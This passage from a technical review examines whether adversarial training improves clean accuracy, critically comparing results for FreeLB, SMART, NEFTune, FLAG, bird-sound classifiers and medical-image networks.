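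| Task | Training examples | Radius ε | Standard | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,500 | 0.15 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 0.4 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 7,000 | 0.3 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 8,500 | 0.2 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 67,000 | 0.6 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 108,000 | 0.15 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
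| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 0.45 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| MNLI (implication, many genres) | 393,000 | 0.2 | 90.2 | 90.6 |

The two largest gains are on small datasets, RTE and CoLA. The RTE gain amounts to only seven examples, and the standard deviation between seeds was 1.2 to 1.7 points. The CoLA gain is more convincing, at about five times its standard error.

Ordinary PGD also matched or beat the published RoBERTa scores on all eight tasks, gaining 1.7 points on CoLA and 0.3 on MNLI. It trains only on adversarial examples, which usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs. The difference between text and photographs therefore doesn't depend on FreeLB's training method.

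Zhu and colleagues list only the best radius for each task, so their results don't show where the gain begins or whether a larger radius would turn it into a loss. They also report these gains on development sets, which researchers normally use to choose such settings, so some of the improvement may come from choosing settings that happened to score well on those sets. On GLUE's hidden test sets, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, a smaller model, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of RoBERTa ensembles from 88.5 to 88.8.

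On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the size of FreeLB's gain depended on the baseline. Its development accuracy was 1.25 points above the researchers' own RoBERTa baseline but only 0.4 above the published one. On the test set, the gain over the published model was 0.1 points.

Dropout made a large difference here, as it did for pyramid training on images. FreeLB switches off the same random parts of the network at every attack step. When Zhu and colleagues switched off a new random set at each step, the gain fell from 2.5 to 1.5 points on RTE and from 3.6 to 1.7 on CoLA.

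### SMART: a penalty on changed predictions

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ordinary loss on unaltered sentences and adds a virtual adversarial penalty on how much a small shift of the embeddings can change the model's predictions. It also penalizes updates that move the predictions far from those made with a running average of earlier weights.

They removed each penalty in turn while fine-tuning BERT-base. The table gives accuracy in percent.

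| Training | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Both penalties | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Without the embedding perturbation | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Without the penalty on large updates | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 |

On RTE, either penalty alone gives nearly all of the 7.7-point gain. That suggests the baseline was overfitting its 2,500 examples and that several kinds of regularisation would have helped. On MNLI, which has over 150 times as many examples, the embedding perturbation helps more than the other penalty, adding 0.9 points alone compared with 0.3.

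The perturbation size was 0.00001 per embedding value in every experiment. BERT-base uses 768 values per token, so the maximum L2 length for a 100-token input is about 0.003, a fiftieth of the smallest radius in the FreeLB table. A penalty on changed predictions shrinks with the square of the radius, so it is surprising that such a small radius could affect MNLI results at all. Jiang and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread between seeds, and did not vary the perturbation size. Repeating the run with the size set to zero would be a useful check.

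The SMART experiments varied the amount of training data, using a version of BERT already trained on several tasks. On SNLI, another test of whether one sentence implies another, SMART added 0.6 points with 549 training examples, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936 and 0.1 with 549,367. The smaller gains with the two larger training sets fit the idea that small perturbations mostly reduce overfitting.

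The larger gains on small tasks may not carry over to new data. With RoBERTa, SMART scored 92.0% on RTE's development set, 5.4 points above the published baseline. On the hidden test set, it scored 87.9%, slightly below the 88.2% of the published RoBERTa entry. That entry combined several models, so the comparison is unfair to SMART, but a five-point gain should still have put SMART ahead.

### Large language models

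FreeLB and SMART date from 2019, when a model with a few hundred million parameters counted as large. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested FreeLB while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 to follow instructions. They compared FreeLB with their own method, which adds random noise to the embeddings. They scored each fine-tuned model by the share of 805 prompts on which ChatGPT preferred its answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

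| Fine-tuning of LLaMA-1 7B | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 62.3 |
| FreeLB, after tuning | 63.5 |
| Random noise | 67.5 |

A win rate near 63% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.7 points, so FreeLB's gain of 1.2 points could be chance. The gain from noise is larger, but Jain and colleagues picked the best of three noise levels using the same prompts and judge. In most image experiments, random noise had a much smaller effect than an adversarial attack of the same size. Here the noise had a larger effect, though it and the attack may have differed in size.

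A win rate also differs from clean accuracy. Noise made LLaMA-2's answers 1.5 to 3 times as long, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Prompting a standard model for a long, comprehensive answer recovered about half of the gain in win rate. Scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same with noise.

Recent work on large language models perturbs embeddings mainly to make models resist harmful prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the adversarial examples that a model handles worst. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a larger embedding radius lowers an upper bound on the error under attack. This result supports using larger perturbations, but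 it doesn't address accuracy on ordinary prompts.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists FreeLB as improving generalisation in most scenarios, but the comparison on LLaMA-1 gives little evidence that this holds for large models that generate text.

### FLAG: perturbing the nodes of a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies a node using its own features, such as the words in a paper's abstract, and those of its neighbours. *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted FreeLB to these networks under the name FLAG. Its attack changes the features but not the edges.

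FLAG starts with random noise of up to α in each feature, then takes two steps of size α in the direction that raises the loss. It updates the weights using the average of the gradients at all three points. There is no projection, so the step size sets the perturbation radius, which is at most 3α per feature.

They tested FLAG on 34 combinations of network and dataset, with ten seeds each. The average score rose in 30 and fell in four. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The measure differs between datasets, so only the two scores in each row are comparable.

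| Dataset | Network | Standard | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories | GAT | 79.45 | 81.76 |
| Product categories | GraphSAGE | 78.70 | 79.36 |
| Subjects of papers | GraphSAGE | 71.49 | 72.19 |
| Subjects of papers | GAT | 73.65 | 73.71 |
| Protein functions | GraphSAGE | 77.68 | 76.57 |
| Drug interactions | GraphSAGE | 53.90 | 63.31 |

The 2.3-point gain for GAT on product categories is about ten times its standard error, so it is far more certain than most of the gains on images. Extra compute doesn't fully explain it. When Kong and colleagues cut the number of epochs so that FLAG took about as long as standard training, accuracy was 80.64%, which preserved about half of the original gain. The baseline was also already regularised with dropout, which by itself had raised accuracy from 75.67% to 79.45%.

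Separate batch normalisation for clean and perturbed inputs turned losses into gains on ResNets, but on the graph of papers it added only 0.07 points for one network and 0.02 for another.

The best step size ranged from 0.0001 on one graph of academic papers to 0.02 for a simple network on product categories. Kong and colleagues describe the gain on product categories as stable across settings for GraphSAGE and GAT, but they chose a separate step size for most combinations of network and dataset. They took most of the baselines from a public leaderboard, so they tuned FLAG but did not retune those baselines.

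They suggest that adversarial training helps when inputs are discrete. A word either appears in an abstract or doesn't, so a small perturbation can't turn one real input into another. To test this, they made the features of Cora, a small citation graph, continuous by adding Gaussian noise. Training with a one-step attack raised accuracy on the original features but lowered it once the noise was strong enough.

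The Cora test supports the idea but doesn't isolate the effect of discrete features, because adding noise also makes the features less informative. The idea also fits text, where inputs come from a fixed vocabulary, and the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST, where adversarial training at a moderate radius did not lower accuracy. But discrete inputs can't be a general requirement if the gains on bird recordings are real, because sound is continuous.

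### Bird recordings

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings made by people aiming microphones at individual birds. They tested the networks on recordings from stationary microphones, which pick up wind, background noise and several species at once. The networks take each recording as input in the form of a spectrogram, an image of how loud each frequency is over time.

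The researchers tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and AudioProtoPNet, which adds a final stage that compares a recording with learned examples of each species. One attack raised the classification loss, and another changed the network's internal features as much as possible. The score is class-mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks recordings containing a given species above the rest, averaged over all species. A perfect score is 1.

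| Network and attack | Standard | ε = 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, loss | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ConvNeXt, features | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| AudioProtoPNet, loss | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AudioProtoPNet, features | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 raised ConvNeXt's score from 0.47 to 0.56 on recordings from a nature reserve called Powdermill, but the researchers had used the same recordings to choose that radius. On seven other test sets, which played no part in the choice, the same attack and radius raised ConvNeXt's average score from 0.38 to 0.41, a third of its gain on Powdermill, and AudioProtoPNet's from 0.38 to 0.42.

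The scores reflect both clean accuracy and distribution shift, the difference between training and test recordings. The networks may have improved because they cope better with noisy field microphones, and they might gain nothing on new recordings like those they trained on. Heinrich and colleagues found that datasets with a larger estimated shift tended to gain more, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.75 for the two attacks. With only seven datasets, even the correlation of 0.75 is not significant at the usual 5% level.

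The sweep also raises doubts about the role of the radius. Most of the gain appears at 0.001, and when the attack is on features, a radius a hundred times larger adds at most 0.01. Salman and colleagues' widest network showed a similar jump in transfer accuracy at their smallest radius, and here too a difference in procedure could be responsible. All the adversarial runs perturbed the network's weights as well as its inputs, while the standard run perturbed neither. Perturbing the weights is closely related to sharpness-aware minimisation, which raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 without changing the images.

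A radius of 0.001 is enough to affect these networks. Attacks of that size lowered the standard ConvNeXt's score by roughly 16% on the seven test sets. A training run with weight perturbation but an input radius of zero would show how much the input perturbation adds.

Heinrich and colleagues trained each model with five seeds and kept only the one with the lowest validation loss, so their results don't show how much performance varied between seeds. The share of recordings that contained the network's top guess rose on average by only one percentage point for ConvNeXt and three for AudioProtoPNet. ConvNeXt's share fell from 61% to 53% on recordings from the High Sierra Nevada.

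### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, found a clear drop in accuracy. They trained a wide ResNet on five datasets of small medical images, including tissue samples, retinal scans and chest X-rays, at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. They used the TRADES loss function, which keeps the ordinary loss on clean images. The table covers the two datasets with large drops. It gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) in percent, on the original test images and on versions with noise, blur and other corruptions.

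| Dataset | Clean, standard | Clean, adversarial | Corrupted, standard | Corrupted, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 88.6 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans | 82.9 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 60.9 |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 12 points, and training at 8/255 lowered it slightly further. Adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images for every dataset except the chest X-rays. The comparison is fairer than most because Mouton and colleagues searched over 32 settings for each standard network and trained it with the same modern techniques as the adversarial one.

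To find out what adversarial training removes, they built a training set in which only weak patterns agree with the labels:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each training image it gets right, pick a random class and alter the image by at most 4/255 so that the network chooses that class.
3. Give the altered image the label of the chosen class.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

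To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary scans with wrong labels. Yet the network trained on it reached 59.2% accuracy on real tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Changes of at most 4/255 can therefore carry a lot of information about the label, which a network loses if it learns to ignore them. The experiment doesn't show whether these patterns are signs of disease or traces of how clinics prepared and scanned the samples.

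Mouton and colleagues tested only radii of 4/255 and 8/255, so their results do not show whether a radius of 1/255 or less would lower accuracy. The weak-feature model predicts a gradual loss starting at very small radii if the useful patterns vary in strength, but training at 1/255 or less could be almost harmless if nearly all of them are stronger than one grey level.

### What the successes have in common

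Small labelled datasets help explain the gains in text. They may also help explain the gains for product categories, where only 8% of the nodes have training labels. But a small dataset doesn't guarantee a gain. Two of the medical datasets were small enough to need smaller training batches, and they lost accuracy too. Adversarial training at a very small radius also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class.

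Whether a model was pretrained doesn't explain the mixed results either. The language and bird-sound models that gained were pretrained, but the graph networks gained without pretraining. Pretrained vision transformers lost clean accuracy when Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned them at a radius of 1/255.

Distribution shift is a better explanation for the gains. Bird recordings and several graph datasets have test data that differ from the training data. On medical images, the same networks were less accurate on clean scans but more accurate on corrupted ones. Training with small perturbations also raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lowered it on clean ones. But distribution shift can't explain the gains on GLUE, where most tasks draw their training and test examples from similar sources.

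The size of the perturbation doesn't separate the cases where accuracy rose from those where it fell. The spectrograms are scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, so the radius of 0.1 for bird recordings is about a tenth of a standard deviation. In typical photographs, a tenth of a standard deviation would be around 6 grey levels, more than the 4 that lowered accuracy on medical images. The weight on the adversarial term may matter as much. Mouton and colleagues weighted it five times as heavily as the ordinary loss, while Heinrich and colleagues weighted the two equally.

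On bird recordings, adversarial training beat the standard baseline even at the largest radius. Kong and colleagues report a consistent gain on product categories as they varied FLAG's settings. The medical networks lost accuracy at both radii. None of these studies shows a gain at small perturbation sizes that becomes a loss at larger ones.
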